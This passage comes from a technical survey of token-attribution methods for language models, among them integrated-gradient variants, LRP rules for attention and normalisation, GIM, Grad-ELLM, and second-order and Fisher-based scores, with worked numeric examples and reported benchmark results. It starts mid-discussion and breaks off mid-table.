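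Even with a good reference, the points between two embeddings are usually not words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model never learned to process them. Their method, discretized IG, bends the path towards real words. It starts at the word's embedding *w* and works back to the reference *w′* in *m* steps, repeating this procedure:

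1. Search the nearest neighbours of *w* in the vocabulary for an anchor word.
2. Keep each entry of the anchor's embedding that lies between the matching entries of *w* and *w′*. Replace each of the others with the entry of *w*, moved one *m*-th of the way towards *w′*.
3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and start the next round from the anchor.

Suppose *w* is (4, 2), *w′* is (0, 0), the anchor is (3, 2.5) and there are ten steps. The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 2.5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so it is replaced by 1.8, which is one tenth of the way from 2 to 0. The next point is therefore (3, 1.8). One version of the method uses as the anchor the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another uses the one with the most entries already in range. The score is the sum of each point's gradient multiplied by the step to the next point.

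Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and were used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For DistilBERT on short review sentences, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. In one removal test, they deleted the top-scored 20 per cent of words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. This drop, called comprehensiveness, rose from 0.248 with IG to 0.310. They report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

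Their component ablation leaves some doubt about the explanation. When they picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, most of the improvement remained for DistilBERT on two sets of reviews, so the path apparently did not need to follow a sensible sequence of neighbouring words. A more accurate sum did not explain the improvement either. Adding midpoints to the path cut the completeness error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent but made another removal score slightly worse.

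Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objected instead that IG moves every word at once, so the sentences along the path may mean something else or nothing at all. Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask embedding to its real embedding and holds the rest of the sentence at its real values. Enguehard also reran the older methods with mask tokens instead of padding as the reference. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) for DistilBERT on the short review sentences.

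| Method | Padding as reference | Mask as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (no reference) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 |

Changing the reference improved IG far more than using a non-straight path did. With mask tokens, plain IG beat discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that staying near real words is what matters. Sequential IG beat plain IG in seven of the nine.

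Completeness gives a simpler reading of sequential IG. Since only one word moves, the entries of its score add up to

f(x) − f(x with word i masked),

as Enguehard shows. This is the removal effect of a single word, with a mask in its place. Dividing all the scores by a common factor, as the method then does, leaves the ranking unchanged. Apart from numerical error, then, we could get the same ranking without any gradients, by masking each word in turn. For a 25-word sentence this takes 26 runs of the model, while sequential IG with ten steps takes 250 gradient evaluations. It is also less surprising that the method does well in tests that remove words.

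Sequential IG also has the same weakness as one-at-a-time removal. In the example with two sufficient facts, it gives both facts a score of zero, while IG gives each a half. Its scores also no longer add up to the total change from a fully masked sentence. On BERT, the average discrepancy was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG with the same number of steps.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) again uses curved paths near real words and reports gains on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering. Enguehard suggests that sequential IG could also work on models like GPT-2, with padding as the reference, but tested it only on three models that have a mask token.

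### The near-zero part of the path

Liu and colleagues compared the gradient norm with IG in LLaMA-3.2, a current decoder-only model, using the text in which it predicts a person's politics. IG started from an all-zero reference and used 100 points on the path, so it took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient norm. The gradient norm had picked out "Columbia", but IG gave much of the score to tokens at the start of the text.

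To find out why, they plotted the gradients at separate points on the path. At *α* = 0.01, every embedding is a hundredth of its original length, so the input is almost all zeros. The gradients there were large and concentrated on the first few positions, falling off roughly exponentially through the text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of early tokens to receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Further along the path, function words often scored highest. The pattern matched the gradient at the real prompt only near *α* = 1. They conclude that much of IG's path runs through inputs unlike any text, and that the large gradients there dominate the sum.

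The plots support this for the score that Liu and colleagues computed, which is not quite standard IG. They take the length of the elementwise product, as in their version of gradient × input, whereas standard IG adds up its entries. Their scores therefore don't add up to the change in the output. A token at the start of the text could score high by their measure but low by the usual sum.

Completeness makes it possible to measure how much the near-zero stretch contributes to the standard IG total. The first tenth of the path contributes exactly *f*(0.1*x*) − *f*(0), which takes two runs of the model and no gradients to compute. If the logit were 2 at zero, 10 at a tenth of full length and 14 on the real prompt, two-thirds of the total would come from inputs that barely resemble text. The comparison with the gradient norm does not include this measurement.

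A defender of IG can also reply that the problem is the all-zero reference. On a path between two matched prompts, every embedding that the prompts share keeps its real value, so the input never comes near a row of zeros. The changing tokens still pass through points that are not words, but Enguehard's results suggest that this matters less than the choice of reference, at least for classifiers. A single gradient also lacks completeness. Its scores need not add up to any particular total, and in the opening example they miss the whole rise. But the objection is serious for the usual case of a decoder-only model and a zero reference. Completeness does not answer it, because a sum can match the change in the output exactly even when most of that change happens on inputs that no one would ever give the model.

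### When the whole path is flat

Pramanik and colleagues make a stronger claim, that IG can fail in the same way as a plain gradient if the path never leaves a flat region. Their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2),

with (−1, −1) as the reference and (0, 0) as the input. The expression inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2 along the path and never becomes positive, so every gradient is zero and so is IG. They call this a failure because the inputs do matter nearby: at (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1.

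However, the output is zero at both the reference and the input, so there is no change to explain. Completeness requires the scores to add up to zero, and since the output stays constant along the path, there is no reason to give one input a positive score and the other a negative one. If the input is (2.1, 0) instead, the path enters the region where the function rises, and IG gives about 0.076 to *x*₁ and 0.024 to *x*₂, which add up to 0.1. The same reply applies to the version with smooth functions, where the gradients on the path are tiny but not zero. The scores there are small because the output hardly changes.

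The example does show that IG attributions describe the reference and the input, not what the model would do elsewhere. Pramanik and colleagues use the example to argue for adding second derivatives, but those would not help here, because the function is flat around (0, 0) and its second derivatives there are also zero.

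## Correcting gradients for attention and normalisation

Integrated gradients deals with misleading gradients by averaging many of them along a path. Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it goes through the transformer's normalisation steps and attention heads. Both keep some total fixed, so when one token's contribution shrinks, the others grow to compensate. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it can be close to zero even for a token that contributed a lot.

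### How normalisation cancels the scores

Consider a layer that only divides a vector *x* by its length, so that *y* = *x*/‖*x*‖. The normalisation in Llama models does this apart from some constant factors. Multiplying *x* by any positive number *c* leaves *y* unchanged, so a target *f* that depends on *x* only through *y* satisfies

f(cx) = f(x).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to *c* and set *c* to 1. The right-hand side does not depend on *c*, so its derivative is zero. The chain rule turns the left-hand side into gradient × input, and therefore

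Σ_k x_k ∂f/∂x_k = 0.

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying a layer's input by *c* multiplies its output by *cⁿ*, the gradient × input scores add up to *n* times the output. For a linear layer without a bias term, *n* is 1, so the scores add up to the output. For normalisation, *n* is 0, so the scores at the layer's input add up to zero, even though the layer passes on all the information that later layers use.

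Suppose one token adds (3, 0) to the vector and another adds (2, 0), and the target is the first entry of *y*. The vector is then (5, 0) and the target is 1. Slightly lengthening or shortening the vector does not change the target, so both tokens score zero. Removing either token does not change the target either, because the layer rescales the remaining vector to length one.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as a failure of conservation, the requirement that the scores entering a layer have the same total as the scores leaving it. In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant *ε* to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so only a fraction *ε*/(variance + *ε*) of the total survives. With a variance of 1 and *ε* at one millionth, about a millionth of the total survives.

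A whole transformer does not lose everything in this way, because the running sum bypasses the normalisation before each block. But contributions that travel through the blocks are distorted, and everything passes through the final normalisation before the logits. The gradient × input scores of a prompt add up to the rate at which the target changes as all the embeddings are scaled up together, and this rate has no fixed relation to the logit. In one model that Ali and colleagues tested, a handwritten-digit classifier, the totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

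### How attention cancels the scores

An attention head gives each position *j* a score *a_j*, turns the scores into weights *s_j* with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors *v_j*. Let *g_j* be the slope of the target with respect to the weight *s_j* when the other weights stay put. The derivative of the softmax then gives

∂f/∂a_j = s_j (g_j − Σ_k s_k g_k).

The bracket compares position *j* with the weighted average of all positions. The slope is near zero if the head reads much the same from other positions, even when position *j* has a large weight and a useful value. The slopes for all positions add up to zero because raising every score equally changes no weight.

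Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, so the output changes only when both are suppressed. They call this attention self-repair. To look for it in seven current models, they searched for influential heads whose main positions had nearly equal *g_j*. It occurred in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times, depending on the model and dataset.

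Self-repair hides only part of a token's effect. The gradient through the token's value vector remains, but the credit for attracting attention, which belongs to the key at position *j* and the query at the attending position, is lost.

Attention can also inflate scores, because it multiplies quantities that depend on the same input. In another example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Gradient × input gives 180 through the query and another 180 through the key, for a total of 360. This doubling is the *n* = 2 case of Euler's theorem.

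### Holding weights and lengths constant

Ali and colleagues propose a correction, called CP-LRP in later papers, that takes the same prompt and target as gradient × input and leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it treats every attention weight and normalising factor as a constant and computes gradient × input as usual. In the example with (3, 0) and (2, 0), the length stays fixed at 5, so the tokens score 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to the target. Each token gets one signed score, and the total is close to the logit except for the part absorbed by the bias terms. The method takes no longer than gradient × input and is usually faster, since there is less to differentiate.

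Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older family of methods that starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, in proportion to what each input contributed.

Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on seven text classification datasets. They started from a sentence of unknown-word tokens, restored the real words in order of attribution score, highest first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On short film reviews, the area was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with constant normalising factors and 0.908 with both. Holding the normalising factors constant gave the larger gain on all seven datasets.

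A drawback of holding attention weights constant is that tokens receive no credit for directing attention. For example, in the prompt "Anna's car is red. Ben's car is blue. The colour of Ben's car is", "blue" can receive credit for its content, but the second "Ben" receives none for helping to direct attention to "blue" rather than "red".

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let credit flow through the attention weights as well. They start with the value of the target, which they call relevance, and pass it backwards with a separate rule for each operation:

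- **Normalisation:** each entry passes its relevance straight through, which has the same effect as a constant normalising factor.
- **Matrix products:** each entry of an attention output is a sum of products, one weight times one value. Each product receives relevance in proportion to its size and gives half to the weight and half to the value. The product of queries and keys follows the same rule, which removes the double counting.
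- **Softmax:** the relevance *R* of the weights passes to the scores by the formula R(a_i) = a_i (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_k R(s_k)).

If *R*(*s_i*) is *s_i g_i*, the softmax formula is *a_i* times the slope derived above. AttnLRP therefore treats products and normalisation differently but keeps the ordinary derivative of the softmax, including its self-repair. The formula also does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output should not count as any input's contribution. *Revisiting LRP* argues that relevance is also lost because existing rules ignore the encoding of token positions.

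The output is again one signed score per token, along with scores for the model's internal neurons. The scores take about as much computation as one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate values.

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, gradient × input scored 0.18, IG 4.05, CP-LRP 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. On questions whose answers appear in the text, AttnLRP gave its top score to a token of the answer 96 per cent of the time on Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, an older design, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its gated feed-forward layers and to the softmax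 that chooses between them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' rules lacked rules for the feed-forward blocks, so AttnLRP's advantage may come as much from those blocks as from attention.

### GIM

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method that Edin and colleagues propose, tries to correct for self-repair itself. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

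1. It holds normalising factors constant.
2. It halves the gradient at three kinds of product: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two branches of a gated feed-forward block.
3. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights, and uses the flattened weights in the derivative.

To see the effect of the third change, suppose three positions have scores of 0, 0 and −5 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The third position has a weight of 0.3 per cent, and the slope for the first is 0.0017. At a temperature of 2, the third position's weight rises to 3.9 per cent and the formula gives a slope of 0.019 for the first. The first position gets more credit because its value now differs more from the weighted average. If all three values were equal, flattening the weights would leave the slope at zero.

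GIM scores each token by multiplying the modified gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a blank space. It needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a little work to store the normalising factors and recompute the softmax.

Edin and colleagues compared methods on classification, question answering and fact checking by replacing tokens with the embedding of a blank space. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output as increasing numbers of the top-scored tokens are replaced. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scored tokens are replaced first, so it should be low. Across five Llama and Qwen models and six datasets, their published comprehensiveness scores average 0.44 for gradient × input, 0.40 for IG and 0.69 for both AttnLRP and GIM. GIM scored higher than AttnLRP in 17 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, lower in 9 and the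 same in 4. Its advantage was clearer on sufficiency, where it averaged 0.36 and AttnLRP averaged 0.39. GIM may benefit from using the test's replacement embedding as its reference.

The component ablation is more informative. The table averages the published scores over the same six datasets and five models, one of them from the Gemma family.

| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
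|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without constant normalising factors | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The paper's main new idea, a correction for self-repair, contributes least. Self-repair is common, but correcting for it barely changes which tokens rank highest. Halving the gradient at each product matters most, perhaps because the running sum bypasses the products. The gradient along a path through many products shrinks with every halving, while the gradient along the direct path keeps its full size.

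The newest comparison covers real failures of language models. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP for their contrastive study and also ran CP-LRP and a plain gradient. Their perturbation test took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, and both did much better than the gradient. In one case, where the model had to choose between a comma and "and", both LRP methods picked out "not allowed" and "commas" in the instructions, but the gradient did not. Tan and colleagues conclude that either LRP method would have worked.

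### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine gradients and attention more directly. Their method, Grad-ELLM, takes the logit *l* of the next token and computes its gradient only as far as the output *o* of the attention block in each chosen layer. The score of position *i* in a layer is

H_i = ReLU( Σ_c (∂l/∂o_c) λ_i v_ic ),

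where *c* runs over the entries of the attention output, *v_ic* is an entry of the value vector at position *i*, and *λ_i* is a softened attention weight. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The method combines the scores of several layers and rescales the result.

With the real attention weights, the expression inside the ReLU would be the position's first-order contribution to the logit through its value vector, much as in CP-LRP. Grad-ELLM instead uses softened weights, which it gets by rescaling the query-key products so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, products of 10, 8 and 2 give real weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, but softened weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. Huang and Chan soften the weights to bring out tokens that resemble the attended one and probably carry similar information. However, the attribution score then no longer uses the weights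 the model used, and in their own deletion test on Llama-3.1-8B the real weights did slightly better.

A second approximation is to treat the score at position *i* as the score of the word there. In a late layer, the value vector at that position already contains information from earlier tokens, so the score belongs to the position more than to the word. The user must also choose the number of layers, and Huang and Chan chose it for each model and dataset with the same metrics they used for evaluation. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the method took 0.32 seconds per review, compared with 0.63 for gradient × input and 6.45 for IG with 16 steps.

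### What justifies a changed backward pass

All these methods alter the backward pass, so the modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the model. A true derivative predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input, but a modified gradient is not guaranteed to. Conservation cannot replace this guarantee, because dividing the logit equally among all the tokens would also conserve the total.

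*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the new rules can depend on the order of multiplication. When 2, 3 and 4 are multiplied to give 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives AttnLRP scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any input to zero removes the whole 24. The paper then compares two small attention networks without softmax that differ only in this order, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. IG gave identical scores for both networks, as its axioms require, but its correlation with the effects of removing single inputs was −0.37, so a method can score equivalent networks identically and still be inaccurate.

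The reply is that the plain derivative, though exact, measures the effect of a tiny change to one token while everything else readjusts, whereas we usually want to know what the token contributed. Edin and colleagues make this argument for inputs that can substitute for each other, like the two facts about the lawyer in Palm Coast.

This reply is persuasive when tokens duplicate each other, but the readjustment is sometimes a real part of a token's effect. Suppose one token adds (3, 0) to the vector before normalisation, another adds (0, 4), and the target is again the first entry of the result. The target is 0.6. Removing the second token raises it to 1, because that token was reducing the first token's contribution after normalisation. Gradient × input gives the second token a score of −0.38, which has the right sign. Treating the normalising factor as constant gives it a score of zero.

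A modified gradient therefore has to be justified by tests, and the result depends on which test is used. You et al. compared scores on BERT with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, with most of the difference coming from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When tokens were removed cumulatively, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. GIM aims to estimate the effect of removing several things together, so it would score worse on a test that masks one token at a time in the cases it is meant to correct.

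## What second derivatives add

Second derivatives keep the ordinary gradient's accuracy for small changes, unlike a modified backward pass, and can extend it to somewhat larger ones. Some methods use second derivatives to correct a first-order estimate, while others use the amount of curvature itself as a score. The Taylor expansion is the usual justification for both, but the two approaches can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

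### Correction or curvature score

The second-order correction is a signed change in the model's output. If removing token *i* changes its embedding by *δ_i*, we add ½ *δ_i*ᵀ*H_ii* *δ_i* to the change the gradient predicts. A curvature score leaves out the step *δ_i* and measures only the size of the token's entries in the Hessian. Pramanik and colleagues' HETA method, which combines curvature with attention and masking, uses the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the token's rows as its curvature score.

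Consider the function

g(a, b) = 3a + 10(b − 0.1)²

at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, where its value is 3. The table shows what happens when we set each input to zero.

| Input | Slope | Second derivative | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| b | 0 | 20 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The second-order prediction is exact because *g* has no higher-order terms. The curvature score is 0 for *a* and 20 for *b*, so *b* ranks first even though *a* accounts for the whole output. A large second derivative means the slope changes quickly, but *b* moves by only 0.1, and the correction depends on the square of that distance. A curvature score is also zero for any input that acts linearly, however strong its effect.

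The proof that HETA improves on gradients alone assumes that its curvature scores track the size of the second-order terms. HETA adds these scores as positive amounts, but the actual terms can be positive or negative. In this example, removing *b* raises the output, so *b* contributes −0.1, and adding a positive amount moves the estimate away from that value. Curvature does indicate how soon the gradient becomes inaccurate as the input changes.

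### The Hessian of a log-probability

When the target is log *p_w*, the Hessian splits into two parts. Let *J* hold the derivatives of every logit with respect to all the embeddings, let *p* be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let *e_w* be a vector with 1 for token *w* and 0 elsewhere. The gradient derived earlier is then

∇ log p_w = Jᵀ(e_w − p).

The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the model's probabilities and certainty about *w*. To get the Hessian, we differentiate this product again. A small change *δ* in the embeddings changes the logits by *Jδ*, and the softmax turns this into a change of (diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*Jδ* in the probabilities, where diag(*p*) is a matrix with *p* on its diagonal. The slopes in *J* also change, because the logits are curved functions of the embeddings. Together, these two effects give

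H = −Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_v (e_w − p)_v ∇²z_v.

The first term, without its minus sign, is the Fisher information, *F*. For a nudge *δ*, *δ*ᵀ*Fδ* is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Computing *F* takes only first derivatives. *F* does not depend on *w*, so it is the same whether we are explaining "Paris" or "Lyon".

The second term adds up the curvature of the logits, weighted by the prediction error. It is the only term that depends on the target token and the only one that needs second derivatives of the network. If we average the Hessian over all possible targets, weighted by their probabilities, the prediction errors cancel and only −*F* remains.

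*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace et al., 2019) derives the first term for ReLU image classifiers. The logits of such a network are linear around almost every input, so the second term is zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher information up to sign. A transformer's logits are curved, so the second term remains.

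The choice of target matters even more for curvature than for slopes. If the target is a logit, the Hessian is ∇²*z_w* alone and contains no Fisher information. Pramanik and colleagues start from the Hessian of the log-probability but allow the Fisher information as a numerically stable substitute. The curvature score then no longer depends on which token we want to explain.

### Fisher Scope

The Fisher information is a natural choice when we want to explain the whole prediction. Fisher Scope, the member of the Jacobian Scopes family that Liu and colleagues designed for this purpose, starts from the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If *p* is the original prediction and *q* the prediction after a nudge *δ*, then

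KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p_v (log p_v − log q_v).

We can expand log *q_v* around the original prompt. The first-order terms add up to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and any increases must match the decreases. The second-order terms contain the probability-weighted average of the Hessians, which is −*F*, so

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Now suppose we nudge only token *t*. The logits are *Wy*, where *y* is the final vector and *W* the unembedding matrix, and the nudge changes *y* by *J_t δ*. The block of *F* for this token is therefore

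F_tt = J_tᵀ M J_t, with M = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The matrix *M* describes how strongly the prediction reacts to movements of *y*. Its eigenvectors *u_1*, *u_2*, … are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues *λ_1*, *λ_2*, …, from largest to smallest, give the strength of the reaction along each. In these terms,

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ_k λ_k (u_kᵀ J_t δ)².

Fisher Scope keeps only the first direction and scores each token by ‖*u_1*ᵀ*J_t*‖. It drops *λ_1* because that factor is the same for every token in the prompt. Since *u_1* depends only on *W* and *p*, the method needs one backward pass and no target token.

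If only two tokens, *a* and *b*, have a real chance of coming next, *M* is approximately *p_a p_b* (*w_a* − *w_b*)(*w_a* − *w_b*)ᵀ, where *w_a* and *w_b* are their rows of *W*. The direction *u_1* then lies along *w_a* − *w_b*, so Fisher Scope ranks the prompt tokens just as the contrastive gradient norm does, but without the user having to specify the rival token.

With more candidates, one direction captures less. If we move a token's embedding a distance *ε* in a random direction, the average KL divergence is *ε*²/(2*d*) times Σ_k *λ_k*‖*u_k*ᵀ*J_t*‖², where *d* is the length of an embedding. Liu and colleagues call this sum the total information at position *t*. On 1,000 story passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, *λ_1* made up about 37 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the first ten about 65 per cent. Using up to 256 directions improved the removal test results only slightly. But the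 37 per cent describes *M* as a whole, so a particular token that acts mainly through the other directions can still receive too low a score.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate Fisher Scope on LLaMA-3.2 3B translating Dante. For "mondo", the model gave "world" a probability close to 1. For a phrase that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", it spread probability over words that would each begin a different translation, and Fisher Scope highlighted several words of the Italian. A score for a single logit would have explained only one of those candidate words. On series of numbers, Fisher Scope gave weak scores to early values, which Liu and colleagues suggest is because it covers the whole vocabulary, including the many tokens that are not numbers. Like the gradient norm, the score has no sign.

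### Computing curvature without the matrix

Curvature scores and second-order corrections do need the second term. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing out the Hessian:

Hv = ∇(∇f · v), with v held fixed.

The first backward pass computes the gradient and records the operations it used. We then take the dot product of the gradient with *v*, and a second backward pass differentiates the result. For the function *g* above, the gradient is (3, 20(*b* − 0.1)). With *v* = (0, 1), the dot product is 20(*b* − 0.1), and differentiating it gives (0, 20), the second column of the Hessian.

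In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured running time on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. First-order estimates took 3.1 seconds per prompt, and adding the second-order correction raised this to 8.9 seconds.

A single Hessian-vector product adds little computation, but correcting every token's removal estimate separately takes one product per token. Removing a token and rerunning the model takes only one forward pass, so measuring a single token's removal effect exactly takes less compute than estimating it to second order.

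A second-order correction saves computation only if one product covers many tokens. We can get this by setting *v* to *δ*, the steps of all the tokens together, and giving token *i* the share

½ δ_i · (Hδ)_i = ½ Σ_j δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j.

But this sum includes the cross blocks with every other token, so it isn't the correction for removing token *i* alone, though it is a reasonable share of the effect of removing all the tokens at once. Zhang and Wang's proposal to read the corrections for all of a model's components from one joint product has the same problem.

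A curvature score has no step to use as *v*, so Pramanik and colleagues multiply the Hessian by random probes, vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A standard use of such probes is to estimate the Hessian's diagonal. If we multiply each entry of *Hr* by the matching entry of the probe *r* and average over many probes, the off-diagonal terms cancel. HETA instead discards the signs by taking the absolute value of each entry of *Hr* before averaging, then sums the results for each token.

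This does not give the sum of absolute entries in HETA's definition. For a row *h*, the average of |*h*·*r*| is always between 0.71 and 1 times the row's Euclidean length. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but their absolute entries add up to 1 and 2. Their probe averages are 1 and 0.75, which reverses the order. For a row of 4,096 equal entries, the probe average is about 80 times smaller than the sum of absolute entries.

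The estimator also leaves out the cross blocks that the definition counts, because each probe is zero outside the token's own embedding. It computes separate products for each token, whereas a probe covering the whole prompt would include the cross blocks and work for all tokens at once.

### When the gradient vanishes

The main argument for a curvature score is that it detects influence where the gradient is close to zero. Pramanik and colleagues write that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish". The earlier ReLU example does not support this, because its second derivatives are zero too.

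Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, given by log(1 + *eᶻ*). Its slope is σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and its second derivative is σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). At *z* = −10, both are about 0.000045. Moving *z* from −10 to 0 raises the function by 0.693. The first-order estimate of this rise is 0.00045. Adding the second-order term increases the estimate to 0.0027, which still misses more than 99 per cent of the change.

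A confident prediction behaves similarly. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of *p* = 0.99. The first token's log-probability has a slope of 1 − *p* = 0.01 with respect to the gap between the two logits, and a second derivative of −*p*(1 − *p*) = −0.0099. If removing a word makes the logits equal, the log-probability falls by 0.68. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 0.05. Adding the second-derivative term raises the estimate to 0.15, which is closer but still less than a quarter of the actual fall.

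When the two logits are linear in the embeddings, a curvature score may rank the tokens in the same order as the gradient. If *d_i* is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to token *i*'s embedding, the token's gradient is (1 − *p*)*d_i* and its diagonal block of the Hessian is −*p*(1 − *p*)*d_i d_i*ᵀ. The gradient's norm is proportional to ‖*d_i*‖ and the block's Frobenius norm to ‖*d_i*‖², so ranking by either norm gives the same order.

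Curvature also fails to recover the scores that normalisation cancels. In the earlier example with (3, 0) and (2, 0), the target stays at 1 when either token moves a little along the first axis, so all its derivatives in that direction are zero. The only nonzero entry in each token's own block of the Hessian is −0.04, for movement along the second axis. A curvature score based on these blocks would give both tokens the same nonzero score, even though removing either token involves no movement along that axis.

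Pramanik and colleagues also prove that the error of a first-order estimate is exactly half of *δ*ᵀ*H*(*ξ*)*δ* for some point *ξ* between the original and the changed input. But *ξ* is usually not the original prompt. In the softplus example, the second derivative at *ξ* must be about 0.014, roughly 300 times its value at *z* = −10. The gradient doesn't capture the change because the function bends further along, which is hard to detect from the curvature at the starting point.

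The argument holds at a stationary point, where the slope is zero because the function has reached a peak, trough or saddle. Input *b* in the function *g* is at a trough, and the correction supplies its whole effect. In a language model, the thousands of slopes for one token are unlikely to all be zero. More likely, the positive and negative terms of gradient × input cancel, so the slope is zero only in the direction of removal. The second-order term then gives the first useful estimate of the removal effect. The size of the Hessian alone still doesn't estimate that effect, because it covers every direction.

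### Confident image classifiers

Singla and colleagues studied when second-order terms change an explanation. For each image, they looked for the pixel change that would most increase the classifier's loss, the negative log-probability of the class, with a penalty on large changes. If they use only the gradient, the best change points along it. Adding the second-order term can change that direction.

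On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the two versions were nearly identical when the classifier was confident and differed clearly when it was not confident. A second network with smooth nonlinear functions showed a similar trend.

They also proved that, for ReLU networks, the Hessian approaches having a single important direction, parallel to the gradient, as the number of classes grows and the total probability of the rival classes approaches zero. Roughly speaking, both the gradient and the Hessian are sums over differences between the slopes of the predicted class and those of each rival. Every difference contains the slopes of the predicted class, and this common part dominates when there are hundreds of rivals.

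The penalty probably contributed to the agreement too. Its strength was half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue plus a constant of 10. As the model's confidence rises, the Hessian shrinks until the constant outweighs it, and both versions then follow the gradient.

Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order version is more faithful for uncertain predictions, but they compared the methods only by how the maps looked. Language models often make confident predictions over vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so the result suggests that the Fisher term will often add little to explanations of these predictions. The result does not cover the curvature of a transformer's logits.

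### Correcting first-order estimates in language models

The best evidence on transformers comes from research on their internal components, such as attention heads. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's output with its output on a second prompt and measure the change in the prediction. Attribution patching estimates that change as the gradient times the difference between the two outputs. This is the same approximation as gradient × input, and researchers can compare it with the exact change measured by activation patching.

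Zhang and Wang write the error of the estimate as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where *δ* is the difference between the two values and the remainder grows with the cube of its length. They first looked for the source of the curvature. The obvious candidate for a neuron is the bend in its own activation function. In three model families, however, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with that local bend. Correcting the estimates with the local value alone produced errors above 750 per cent. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, so a correction has to use second derivatives of the whole network.

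They tested this on several tasks. In one, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second prompt swaps the names. In another, the model completes a fact in which a random token has replaced one word. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order in five steps |
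|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
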